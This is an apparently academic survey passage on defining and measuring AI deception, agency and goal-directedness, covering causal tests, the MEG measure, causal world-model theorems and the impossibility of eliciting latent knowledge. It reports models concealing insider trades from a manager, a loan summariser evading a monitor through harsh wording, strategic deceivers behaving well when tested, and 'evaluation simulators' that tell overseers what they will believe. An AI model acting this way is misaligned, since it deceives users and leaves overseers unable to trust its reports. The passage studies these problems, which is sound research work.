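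A definition of deception also has to exclude hallucination, in which a model makes something up because it lacks the information. An invented citation, for example, may please a user by accident. Chen and colleagues treat such outputs as deception only if they become more likely as the benefit to the system rises, recur in similar contexts, and measurably change what people believe and do. The first condition reintroduces something close to a test of intention, because checking it means varying what the system stands to gain.

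Defining deception without reference to intention lets researchers measure it at scale from outputs alone. In *LH-Deception*, for example, an auditing model read transcripts of 11 frontier models working on long tasks for a simulated supervisor and found more deception when events put the models under pressure. Researchers can learn from such a study how often people would be misled, but not whether a model would stop if misleading them no longer benefited it.

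Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that this gap matters most for lie detectors. To test a detector, we need examples known to be deliberate deception, but many of the usual examples could be reflexes. For example, a dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet and then play in the garden. If it keeps whining when its owner is obviously sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining gets the door opened.

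The same doubt arises about a model that summarised loan applications for a second copy of itself. Training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summaries. The model learned to describe applicants from the other countries more critically. It may have been hiding information from the monitor or just have acquired a habit of harsh wording, and only tests in altered circumstances could show which. Such tests are difficult because a new prompt can lead a model to play a deceptive character or change what it believes, as may have happened with the C-4 instructions.

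Smith and colleagues don't think every harmful falsehood needs this scrutiny. Developers can measure sycophancy from behaviour and train it away, whatever causes it. That seems right as long as the system doesn't adapt to the measurement. A system that deceives strategically might behave well whenever it recognised a test, which would make a count of its deceptive outputs misleading.

### From outputs to mechanisms

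*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) begins with a program that tosses two coins. One determines whether it announces that it will trade on inside information, and the other whether it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, the program announces that it will trade and conceal the trade, but nothing in the program selects concealment because of its effect on anyone.

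He separates four inferences that researchers tend to run together, and tests them on two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B.

One experimenter told models to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". Up to that point, every run had the same text and therefore the same internal state, so no run could contain its own hidden choice. When he later asked for the choice, the answers varied across the ten options. When he instead wrote a secret choice into the prompt, the models gave it about 99.9% of the probability. A model that changes its answer in such a game is therefore not necessarily lying about what it chose.

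**Inferring a preference from an output**

A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and a program then usually picks one at random. The program sometimes picked the false answer even when the models gave the true one a higher probability. When the sampling rule allowed a false answer, about one answer in five was false.

A model may favour a false answer because it is confused, so Shkolnikov tested whether misleading someone was part of the reason. In the test scenario, a trading agent has acted on an insider tip and its manager asks about it. In one version the manager already knows about the tip, so lying can't mislead her. In the other she doesn't. With the payoff unchanged, the preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen when she didn't know. The effect depended heavily on how the questions were worded. It was 59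 points in Gemma and 25 in Qwen for positively framed questions, but only 8 and 1 for negatively framed ones.

This test is a counterpart to Ward and colleagues' test for intention, which makes an outcome certain and checks whether the agent stops working for it, while Shkolnikov makes the outcome impossible. His results also suggest why intentions are hard to attribute to these models. When the agent was told to maximise returns, concealment rose by 12 points in Gemma and 9 in Qwen if it protected the agent's gains, but it also rose by 3 and 4 points if it forfeited them. An agent that followed the stated goal would have become more honest in the second case. This comparison was exploratory, and the models did poorly on checks of whether they had understood the payoffs.

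Shkolnikov compared a prompt that gave the agent a motive for concealing the tip with one that also told it how to do so. The added instruction produced a stronger preference for concealment than the motive alone, by about 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. He doesn't conclude that models can't devise such tactics themselves, and he can't rule out that they learned them from their training data.

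He argues that a deceptive goal supplied by a prompt or by training is not evidence that the model has a goal of its own. Ward and colleagues don't ask where a goal came from, and they count GPT-4 as intending to make the user say "banana" even though the researchers told it to. Their approach seems better for judging what a deployed system is doing, since a manager misled about an insider trade is no better off if the idea came from the prompt. But the origin matters when choosing a remedy, because rewriting the prompt can remove a goal that came from the prompt but may leave one that came from training.

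## Agency and goal-directedness

Analysing a system's intentions or incentives requires treating one of its outputs as a decision node, but nothing so far justifies that choice. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes an experimental test in which a system is an agent if it would adapt its policy when its actions affected the world differently.

A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that happens to be the right size may block a pipe perfectly, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

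### The causal test

The paper's main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so the mouse slips the other way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it chooses left, the probability is 0.3.

The mechanised graph has three ordinary variables: the mouse's choice, its position, and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a mechanism node: the mouse's policy, the chance of slipping, and the chance that the cheese is on a given side.

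1. **Find which mechanisms respond to which.** The experimenter changes one mechanism and holds the others fixed. If the cheese is now on the left 90% of the time, the mouse does better by choosing left, so it switches. It also switches if the ice reverses three quarters of its moves. The policy therefore has an arrow from each of these mechanisms.
2. **Separate ends from means.** The experimenter makes the chance of getting cheese the same in every position. The mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, so its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. Nothing in the model lies beyond the cheese, so the cheese counts as an end.
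3. **Check that the policy responds because of its consequences.** The experimenter makes the mouse's position independent of its choice. The mouse can no longer affect whether it gets the cheese, and it stops responding to where the cheese is.
4. **Label the nodes.** The arrow from the cheese to the policy has survived step 2 and disappeared in step 3. The cheese is therefore a utility and the mouse's choice is a decision.

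These are pre-policy interventions, so the experimenter has to keep each change in place for many trials while the mouse learns about it.

A thermostat fails the test because it would keep switching the heater on whenever the room is cold, even if somebody rewired the heater to cool the room.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions. For example, agents must respond optimally to every change and break ties consistently, and the experimenter must be able to impose any function on any variable. Few real systems allow this, so the procedure is probably most useful as a thought experiment for checking a diagram.

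### What has to adapt

If the thermostat's designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would have built the thermostat differently. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They treat reinforcement learning the same way. Training in a different environment would have produced a different policy, so they count the training process as an agent. The finished policy usually isn't one, because it no longer changes.

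The same reasoning extends to evolution. A plant can't reshape its flowers when its pollinators change, but natural selection may reshape those of its descendants. Even the rock passes the test if we include a plumber who chose it to fit the pipe. Nearly every useful object passes this wider version of the test, so the result means little unless we say which process adapts and how long it takes. For a deployed AI system, it matters whether that process is still running. A developer who retrains a recommender every week keeps adapting it to its users, while a frozen recommender reflects only the users it was trained on.

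Language models are hard to classify as agents or non-agents. A model with frozen weights may still reverse its moves in a game when the prompt explains that the controls are reversed. If we count the prompt as a way of informing the system, the model can pass the test for agency without retraining.

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, ask whether we can consistently interpret a machine's internal states as beliefs about a decision problem that it is solving. They do not consider the process that created the machine. By their definition, even a machine with no outputs can be interpreted as influencing the world.

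### Mistakes in drawing agents

In a common reinforcement learning design, a critic predicts the reward for each action and an actor chooses the action that the critic rates highest. If a modeller represents only the critic as an agent, with accurate prediction as its utility, the state of the world lies on no path from the critic's decision to its utility. The diagram therefore shows no incentive to influence the world, even though the system as a whole acts to obtain reward. The causal test identifies both parts as agents, which shows that it was a mistake to represent only the critic as one. A coarser diagram that treats the two parts as a single agent does show an incentive to influence the world.

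The mechanised graph also shows the problem described earlier with rewarding a recommender for predicted clicks. If the user model comes from past behaviour, the mechanism for predicted clicks depends on the mechanism for opinions, and the ordinary diagram has no arrow for this dependence. Kenton and colleagues conclude that we can trust the graphical criteria for incentives only if no mechanism except a policy depends on another mechanism.

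The test gives wrong results when its assumptions fail. It merges a human and a robot into one agent if they share a utility, and it can miss an agent that affects its own payoff only by changing another agent's policy. The labels also depend on which variables the modeller includes. For example, the mouse's position would count as its utility if the model left out the cheese.

Even the division into variables and mechanisms is up to the modeller. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) point out that one can model essentially the same mouse with or without mechanism nodes, and that the test finds an agent only if the model includes them. They propose a measure that doesn't need mechanism nodes.

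### Predicting behaviour from a goal

Both papers draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett. He holds that we are justified in explaining a system's behaviour by its beliefs and goals, which he calls taking the *intentional stance*, when doing so helps us predict what the system will do. Kenton and colleagues take up his idea that agents are moved by reasons, and test for agency by changing a system's reasons to see whether its behaviour changes. MacDermott and colleagues stay closer to his emphasis on prediction, and measure how much better we can predict a policy if we assume that it pursues a given utility than if we assume nothing.

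Their measure has to allow for agents that pursue a goal imperfectly. For each expected utility that some policy can achieve, they take the most random policy that achieves it, which avoids assuming anything else about the agent. Let $\Pi_U$ be the set of these policies. The *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG) of a policy π towards a known utility U is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{D} \Big(\log \pi'(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}^D) - \log \tfrac{1}{|D|}\Big)\Big],$$

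where |D| is the number of options at decision D. The first logarithm is higher when π′ gives more probability to what the system actually does. The second is the score for treating all options as equally likely.

For a single decision, the policies in $\Pi_U$ choose option d with probability proportional to $e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d,\,\mathrm{pa}^D]}$, where β represents competence. The policy is random at β = 0 and approaches the best policy as β grows.

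Suppose a mouse can see which side the cheese is on and goes towards it 80% of the time. Its utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if not. The best prediction has β = ln 2, which gives "towards" a probability of 2/(2 + 0.5) = 0.8. The average log probability of the mouse's moves is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. A random guess scores ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would have an MEG of 0.69, the maximum for two options, and one that chose at random would have an MEG of 0.

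If we don't know the utility, we take the highest score over a class of candidates $\mathcal{U}$:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_{\mathcal{U}}(\pi) = \max_{U \in \mathcal{U}} \mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi).$$

The class can include every utility that depends only on some chosen target variables. If the target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are only three cases to check (it likes cheese, dislikes it or doesn't care), because rescaling a utility doesn't change the score.

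MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if a set of variables S d-separates the decisions from a target T, the policy is at least as goal-directed towards S as towards T. For example, an agent with a goal for next week must be at least as goal-directed towards the state of the world tomorrow as towards that goal, provided its actions affect next week only through tomorrow's state.

### Experiments in a small grid

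The paper's experiments used CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent gets a reward of 10 in the goal square, −10 in a cliff square and −1 elsewhere, and wind sometimes pushes it towards the cliff. To compute MEG for a known utility, a program raises β if the real policy gets more utility than the predicted one and lowers β if it gets less. For unknown utilities, the program also adjusts a neural network that represents the utility.

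MacDermott and colleagues first made the agent act at random some of the time. When 10% of its moves were random, its score was 2.4 for the true reward and 26.1 for the best utility the program could find. The scores fell to 0.2 and 2.9 at 50%, and both were close to 0 at 90%.

They then made the task easier by adding goal squares, and scored an optimal policy each time:

| Goal squares | Score for the true reward | Score for the best utility found |
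|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

Their explanation is that success at an easy task is weaker evidence that a system was trying to succeed, because more policies do well at it. The slight rise at four squares doesn't fit this pattern. The other score stays high because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicts its behaviour better than the true reward does. With one goal square, the program found a utility that scored lower than the true reward, so its search can miss good candidates.

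The score drops from 37.8 for an optimal policy to 2.4 for one with 10% random moves. This is probably because MEG models a competent agent as one that rarely makes serious mistakes, whereas this agent was as likely to step off the cliff by accident as to make a harmless mistake. An agent that has a goal can therefore score low because of the kind of mistakes it makes.

### Hard cases

A policy that minimises a utility can score as highly as one that maximises it. A mouse that goes towards the cheese only 20% of the time also scores 0.19, because a negative β predicts its behaviour equally well. MacDermott and colleagues accept this, since consistent avoidance is no more likely to be an accident than consistent pursuit. They note that one could make the score negative for policies that do worse than random. The causal test would also find that a cheese-avoiding mouse adapts when the cheese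 moves, but the test's labels don't show whether the mouse wants the cheese or wants to avoid it.

Any deterministic policy perfectly maximises a utility function that rewards exactly what the policy does. MEG excludes this trivial case only if the target variables leave out the system's own actions. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues see little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes.

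Leaving out the actions doesn't always identify the goal. The recommender that always shows the polarising post scores 0.69 both for clicks and for stirred opinions. MEG also couldn't distinguish the two CoinRun agents described earlier on levels where the coin is always at the far right. Changing the environment could separate the two, but MacDermott and colleagues leave that extension to future work.

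A lookup table that lists the right move for each position of the cheese scores 0.69, the same as a mouse that plans. The table fails the causal test unless we include whoever wrote it. A working thermostat also gets the maximum score. The rock does too if we give it a variable with two values, "blocks the pipe" and "doesn't block it", and choose low water flow as the utility.

These scores seem too generous even by Dennett's standard. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes the intentional stance as an explanation for systems too complex to explain by their physics or design. MEG compares the goal's predictions only with random guessing, although a one-line rule would predict the thermostat just as well. An earlier method by Orseau and colleagues compares goal-based explanations with mechanical ones by estimating whether a system is an agent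 or "just a device".

Suppose a language model plays a mouse that loves cheese in half of its games and one that hates cheese in the other half, and always plays the part correctly. Its goal-directedness score is 0.69 within either kind of game. Over all games, its score for cheese alone is 0, because it gets the cheese half of the time. The score returns to 0.69 if the target variables also include the instruction in the prompt, which MacDermott and colleagues recommend for systems that take their goals from an instruction. The measure then detects that the model pursues whatever goal its character has, but not whether it would pursue any goal without a character to play.

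### Is there anything to measure?

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that goal-directedness isn't an objective property. In one of their examples, a maze contains no cheese, so every route is equally good and wandering looks the same as searching. This is a weak objection to maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which is 0 whenever the system can't affect the utility. They reply that 0 is then also the highest possible score, but 0 seems right when the behaviour provides no evidence of goal-directedness.

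Their objection about precision is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese or any food, or may only want to stop another mouse from eating it. In CliffWorld, for example, the narrower goal fitted the agent better than the one it was trained on. They conclude that these measures describe how well a model fits a system, and that several descriptions may be equally valid.

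MacDermott and colleagues partly concede this when they describe MEG as the evidence of goal-directedness that a chosen set of variables provides. But given the same variables, environment and candidate utilities, anyone who computes the score correctly will get the same number. The score can therefore be used to compare two systems on the same task, but not to determine what goals either one really has.

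### Measurements on language models

A language model may fail at a task because it can't do it or because it doesn't fully use the abilities it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They first measure a model's abilities on small subtasks, then simulate how well it would do on a larger task if it used them fully. Their score is

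$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\text{actual performance} - \text{random performance}}{\text{performance with full use of abilities} - \text{random performance}}.$$

In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements of their heights. Suppose random towers average 15 cm and the model's measuring skill would allow 17 cm. If its towers average 16 cm, it scores 0.5.

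The study tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash coming closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one only once. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat.

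The models ranked similarly across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a stable property of each model. But these models are now old, and the study excluded reasoning models because they often invented the environment's responses. It also measured goal-directedness only towards the goal in the prompt, so a model trained to give short answers may stop taking measurements because brevity is a competing goal.

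In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, in small, fully visible mazes. It made optimal moves less often in larger mazes and in mazes with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference, as we would expect if the model was responding to the task rather than to how a particular maze looked.

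When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. With the door removed, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went towards the key. Another maze had two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs and reached the goal in 71.4%, compared with 75.5% in the same maze without a key. Under a measure based only on the goal, these detours would count as random error, although they follow a clear pattern.

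Arghal and colleagues also trained classifiers on the model's internal activity and recovered a rough map of the maze, including the approximate positions of the agent and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. This helps to distinguish a mistaken belief from the lack of a goal, because a move that looks wrong in the real maze may be sensible on the model's map.

Rajcic and Søgaard had less success finding goals inside networks. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and classifiers given the networks' weights could identify the task no better than chance. They argue that too many different sets of weights can serve the same goal, but acknowledge that their classifiers may have been unsuitable. The two results are compatible because Arghal and colleagues examined one model's activity during a task, looking for its map and plans rather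 than a general sign of its goal.

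## What behaviour reveals about an agent's beliefs and goals

Arghal and colleagues had to look inside a language model to find its map of the maze. If an agent does well enough in enough different situations, an observer can in principle recover such a map from its choices alone. But we usually see an agent only in training, and we may not be able to tell from its choices there what it believes about other situations, what goal it is pursuing, or whether it will answer questions honestly.

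### Why robust agents need causal models

A program that predicts rain from a barometer ordinarily needs only the correlation between readings and rain. If we tell it that somebody has jammed the needle at "low", it will predict poorly unless it has learned that the needle doesn't cause rain. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove more generally that an agent that stays close to optimal under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment.

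Interventions can represent changes in an agent's environment, called *shifts*. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that ignores all other variables, such as jamming a gauge's needle or adding five degrees to every temperature. A mixture picks one of several local interventions at random, with known probabilities. The agent learns which shift has occurred and has to choose a policy without retraining. A *policy oracle* gives the agent's policy for each shift. The agent's *regret* is the expected utility it loses compared with the best policy for that shift.

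The theorem assumes that

- the agent makes a single decision, which doesn't affect anything else that its utility depends on (predicting rain qualifies, but steering a car doesn't),
- the best policy depends on the probabilities in the environment, and
- the oracle covers every mixture of local interventions on the environment's variables, including those the agent can't see.

If regret is zero, then in almost all environments the oracle determines the causal graph and all the probabilities for the variables that affect the utility. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as when a variable changes how widely the payoff varies but never its average.

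### Recovering the model from the point where choices switch

Suppose a program predicts "rain" or "dry" without observing anything and earns 1 if it is right. Air pressure is low on 40% of days. It rains on 70% of those days and 20% of the others. We know the payoffs and the list of variables but none of these percentages. We see only what the program predicts under each shift.

1. With probability q we force the pressure to be low, and otherwise we force the weather to be dry. The chance of rain is 0.7q, so an optimal program switches from "dry" to "rain" when 0.7q = 0.5, at q ≈ 0.714. We observe the switch and calculate 0.5/0.714 = 0.7.
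2. With probability q we force the pressure to be high, and otherwise we force rain. The program now switches at q = 0.625, which implies a 20% chance of rain under high pressure. The two chances differ, so pressure affects rain.
3. With probability q we leave everything alone, and otherwise we force rain. The switch at q ≈ 0.833 implies that it normally rains on 40% of days. Given the first two results, pressure must be low on 40% of days.

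The general proof also works backwards from the utility, one variable at a time. The method recovers a surprising amount, since we learned how often the pressure is low even though the program's payoff depends only on rain.

If the program is imperfect, our estimate is less precise. With regret of up to 0.05, the first switch could come anywhere between q = 0.68 and q = 0.75, so our estimate could range from 0.67 to 0.74. When regret is small, the largest possible error grows in proportion to it, and weak causal links may be impossible to detect.

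Conversely, Richens and Everitt prove that an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies for any shift and for any other objective that depends on the same variables. An agent that becomes robust while training on one objective may therefore have learned what it would need to pursue a different one.

The theorem excludes agents that affect their environments, as most agents do. Ceriscioli and Mohan studied this case in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (2025). *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes Ceriscioli and Mohan's result as a partial generalisation of the theorem.

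### Agents that can pursue many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) keep the environment fixed and vary the goal. Their agent sees the full state of the environment and acts over many steps. The environment has finitely many states, its transition probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as cleaning the kitchen, then cleaning the living room, then returning to the charger. It can also be a choice between several sequences. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

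An agent counts as general if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ = 0.2 and the best policy achieves a goal half the time, the agent must achieve it at least 40% of the time. Let P be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. An observer who has the agent's policy can estimate P with an error of at most

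$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

Suppose P = 0.2 and the agent is half as successful as it could be (δ = 0.5). The error is at most 0.08 if the agent can handle goals of depth 101, and at most 0.04 if it can handle depth 401. So even an agent that often fails must know a lot about its environment if it can pursue long goals. Rare events are an exception. If P = 0.001, the bound at depth 101 is about 0.006, six times P, so the agent could be badly wrong about unlikely accidents and still count as general.

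In the proof, the agent chooses between two incompatible goals. Suppose a robot must try the same grip ten times, and the grip works 80% of the time. One goal is to succeed at most r times, and the other is to succeed more than r times. The two goals begin with different actions, so the robot's first move shows which it has chosen. The chance of at most r successes is 0.32 for r = 7 and 0.62 for r = 8. An optimal robot therefore switches to the first goal at r = 8, from which we can infer that the grip's success rate is between about 0.74 and 0.84. More attempts would narrow the range.

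An agent that cares only about its next step doesn't need such a model. It has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. Richens and colleagues prove that its policy places no limits on what P could be.

The model in this theorem also contains less information than a causal model. It gives the probability of each next state, but if pressure and rain change in the same step, it may not show which causes the other. Adapting to a new environment therefore requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

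In both theorems, an agent "has" a model in the sense that someone who knew its complete policy could calculate the model. The agent might not use the model to plan, and even a lookup table with the right move for every goal would have one in this sense. The recovered model describes the real environment because the theorems assume the agent does well there. If we assume only that the agent does nearly as well as possible according to its own beliefs, the same procedure recovers those beliefs.

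### What training behaviour leaves open

The observer in these theorems knows what the agent would do under every shift, or for a large set of goals. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what we can predict from behaviour in one environment. Their agent maximises expected utility according to its own causal model. They assume that the agent is *grounded*, meaning that its beliefs about the effects of each decision are correct in the training environment. They also assume that we have seen the results of every decision there.

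In their example, a medical system chooses between two treatments, which we can call A and B. It will now treat patients who also take a second drug that gives everyone healthy blood pressure. Two causal models fit the training data perfectly but disagree about these patients:

| Share of patients who do well | In training | With the drug, first model | With the drug, second model |
|---|---|---|---|
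| Treatment A | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Treatment B | 60% | 80% | 40% |

If the system has learned the first model, it will choose B, and if it has learned the second, it will choose A. In training, 40% of patients have healthy blood pressure. Half of these patients do well on A and all of them do well on B. But the data don't show how the other 60% would respond if their blood pressure were healthy, and the two models predict different responses.

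We can rule out a treatment only if its best case is worse than the other's worst case. B's worst case is that none of the other 60% of patients do well, which gives it a success rate of 40%. A's best case is that all of them do, which gives it a success rate of 20% + 60% = 80%, so we can't rule out A. We could rule it out if more than two thirds of patients had healthy blood pressure in training and responded at the same rates, because too few patients would then be missing from the data to make A the better treatment.

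Bellot and colleagues call an agent *weakly predictable* if we can rule out at least one decision, and *strongly predictable* if we can rule out all but one. Their condition for ruling out a decision is exact, so if a decision doesn't meet it, some model that fits the training data makes that decision optimal or at least as good as the alternative it is compared with. They also prove that we can't determine from behaviour alone whether a system regards its own decisions as fair or harmful.

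These limits are compatible with the earlier theorems. If we knew that the medical system would choose well for patients on the second drug, we could predict its choice by working out the better treatment ourselves, but success in training doesn't establish that it would choose well for them.

### Truthfulness and honesty

In Bellot and colleagues' example, the agent's objective is given. Friedl and colleagues consider training that also leaves the objective undetermined. They study the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*, which Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed in 2021. The task is to train a capable system to report what it believes, even about *latent* variables, here meaning those its developers can't observe.

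An answer is *truthful* if it is correct, and *honest* if it gives the value that the agent considers most likely given its observations. Suppose a football referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. If he follows them when they are wrong, he is honest but not truthful. Another referee overrules a correct call because he wrongly believes that his linesmen have been bribed. He is also honest but not truthful, but his mistake comes from a faulty model of the world rather than faulty information.

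By this definition, an agent can think its honest answer is probably false. If it assigns a probability of 0.4 to sun and 0.3 each to rain and fog, "sunny" is the honest answer.

Honest and truthful policies coincide if the agent's observations determine the answer with certainty and the agent is capable enough. Friedl and colleagues derive this from Richens and Everitt's theorem, which implies that a sufficiently capable agent has a nearly correct model of the world. Even without certainty, an agent that wants to be right does best by giving its honest guess. Developers who could always reward correct answers would therefore also reward honesty, but in practice they can reward only the answers they believe are correct.

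### The evaluation simulator

Suppose developers train a system to judge whether pieces of code are correct, and an engineer checks its answers. She makes no mistakes in training, but some code elsewhere has faults too subtle for her to find. An *evaluation simulator* is an agent that gives whatever answer the evaluator would believe. If both agents can spot the subtle faults, they answer as follows:

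| Code | Honest agent | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Sound code in training | Correct | Correct |
| Obviously faulty code in training | Faulty | Faulty |
| Subtly faulty code after training | Faulty | Correct |

Training has *goal-environment ambiguity* when two objectives have the same optimal policies in every training situation. "Say what is true" and "say what the engineer believes" are such a pair here. Reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level were another in CoinRun when the coin was always at the far right.

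An agent *misgeneralises* its goal if it behaves optimally for the intended objective in training but, in new situations, behaves optimally for a different objective and does very badly on the intended one. This definition excludes agents that fail because they have lost their skills.

The impossibility theorem (Theorem 5.2) shows when training may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. It assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, that she would make mistakes in some situation outside it, and that the training strategy is *indifferent* between agents that are optimal in training, meaning that, for all the developers know, training could produce any of them.

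To prove this, Friedl and colleagues take an agent that always aims to match the evaluator's answer. The evaluator is always right in training, so this agent is optimal there and, by indifference, training may produce it. In the situation where the evaluator is wrong, the agent gives the same wrong answer.

The outcome is worse if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict (Theorem 5.1). Suppose the engineer approves nine in ten programs with a certain timing fault. An agent that recognises the fault is rewarded 90% of the time for answering "correct" and 10% of the time for answering honestly, so every optimal agent is dishonest about these programs. Unpredictable mistakes do less harm because, if the engineer mislabels one program in ten at random, the honest answer still earns a reward 90% of the time.

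### What the impossibility theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that training may produce an evaluation simulator, but doesn't give a probability. The result depends mostly on the indifference condition. A training algorithm could use only behaviour and still favour honest agents, in which case it wouldn't be indifferent, although Friedl and colleagues' abstract describes the result as covering every feedback-based strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour.

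Such a preference would be an *inductive bias*, a tendency to find some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. Honest answers might be easier to learn, because a simulator must model the engineer's blind spots as well as the code. However, a system trained on human writing may already know much of what engineers overlook. Developers would need evidence about which tendency is stronger before relying on such a bias.

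Developers could also reward or select systems based on their internals, since the honest agent and the simulator may process the code differently even though they behave identically in training. Friedl and colleagues suggest this as future work. It depends on having a reliable way to read the system's beliefs.

Developers can also make training less ambiguous by planting subtle faults in code, so that they know the right answer even when an engineer reading the code would miss it. An agent that only predicted the engineer's opinion would then lose reward. This separates the two objectives for the kinds of fault that developers know how to plant, but not for faults that nobody on the team understands.

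### Do real systems meet the premises?

The main objection to all these theorems is that real systems are not close to optimal, and nobody can test them on every shift. Richens and Everitt's theorem requires low regret under interventions on every relevant variable, including hidden ones. A system that passes many such tests may still fail others. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer shifts have learned part of the causal model, but they don't prove how much.

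The theorem about general agents has a similar weakness, because δ is a worst-case measure. If an agent never achieves one achievable goal, δ = 1 and the error bound is uninformative. Richens and colleagues used a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions to test whether this matters. All their agents failed completely at some goals, yet a simplified version of their procedure still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error. The error also fell with goal depth at the rate the theorem predicts. This suggests that good average performance may be enough for the procedure to work, although the environment was tiny and the agents could see all of it. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theory to agents that see only part of their environment.

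The causal theorem also implies that if a system's responses don't encode an accurate causal model of the variables that matter to its task, the system must do badly under some shift. A developer can use this to look for failures without assuming that the system is close to optimal.

The objection affects some of the results on honesty more than others. Theorem 5.1 and the result that honesty and truthfulness coincide both rely on Richens and Everitt's theorem, so they depend on its assumptions too. Theorem 5.2 doesn't rely on that theorem, because it needs only an evaluation simulator that does as well in training as an honest agent. A suboptimal system can also learn to predict an engineer's opinion.

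Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables, which may be harder to defend for advanced systems. If a question refers to something that has no counterpart in the agent's model, their definition doesn't determine what an honest answer would be.

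## Do the diagrams give insight or restate assumptions?

Every result so far starts from a graph that somebody drew, which invites an objection:

1. The modeller chooses the variables and the arrows.
2. The graphical criteria are theorems, so the arrows alone determine which incentives the graph admits.
3. The modeller therefore put the conclusion in by hand.

The first two statements are true. The third is true only in the sense that axioms already contain the theorems that follow from them. People can accept a set of assumptions without seeing what they imply. The objection is fair for a particular diagram if the modeller could have reached the same conclusion just as easily without it.

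Four other complaints apply however obvious or surprising the conclusion is. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues concede two of them outright:

| Complaint | Position in *Agent Incentives* |
|---|---|
| The criteria identify only possible incentives | Part of the definition of "admits", but not listed as a limitation |
| They give no magnitudes | Conceded |
| They assume optimal policies | Part of the definitions, but not listed as a limitation |
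| Fixed graphs fit changing environments badly | Conceded |

They also concede that the modeller must know the causal relationships, but reply that many of these follow from the system's design. That is true of the arrow from clicks to a recommender's reward, which the designers put there, but not of the arrow from posts to opinions.

### Mistakes about what a graph implies

Diagrams do more than restate what their authors knew, because even specialists make mistakes about what follows from them. In *Welldefined Decision Scenarios*, Nielsen and Jensen (1999) show that an algorithm Shachter had published a year earlier marks an irrelevant observation as necessary. They offered a replacement that they believed was complete, but Everitt and colleagues, who proved their own criterion for value of information, point out two faults in that replacement.

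For a single decision, the test is whether an observation X is still connected to the utility once we know everything the agent observes. But X is one of the things the agent observes, and d-separation treats a known variable as disconnected from all others. Taken literally, the test would therefore miss the high school in the grade example, although the predictor needs it.

To fully repair the test, we must not only leave X out of the known variables but also hold the decision fixed. If the decision isn't fixed, the path gender → prediction → accuracy stays open, and gender wrongly appears to matter. Nielsen and Jensen hold the decision fixed elsewhere in their paper, so they may have meant the right test but written it down carelessly.

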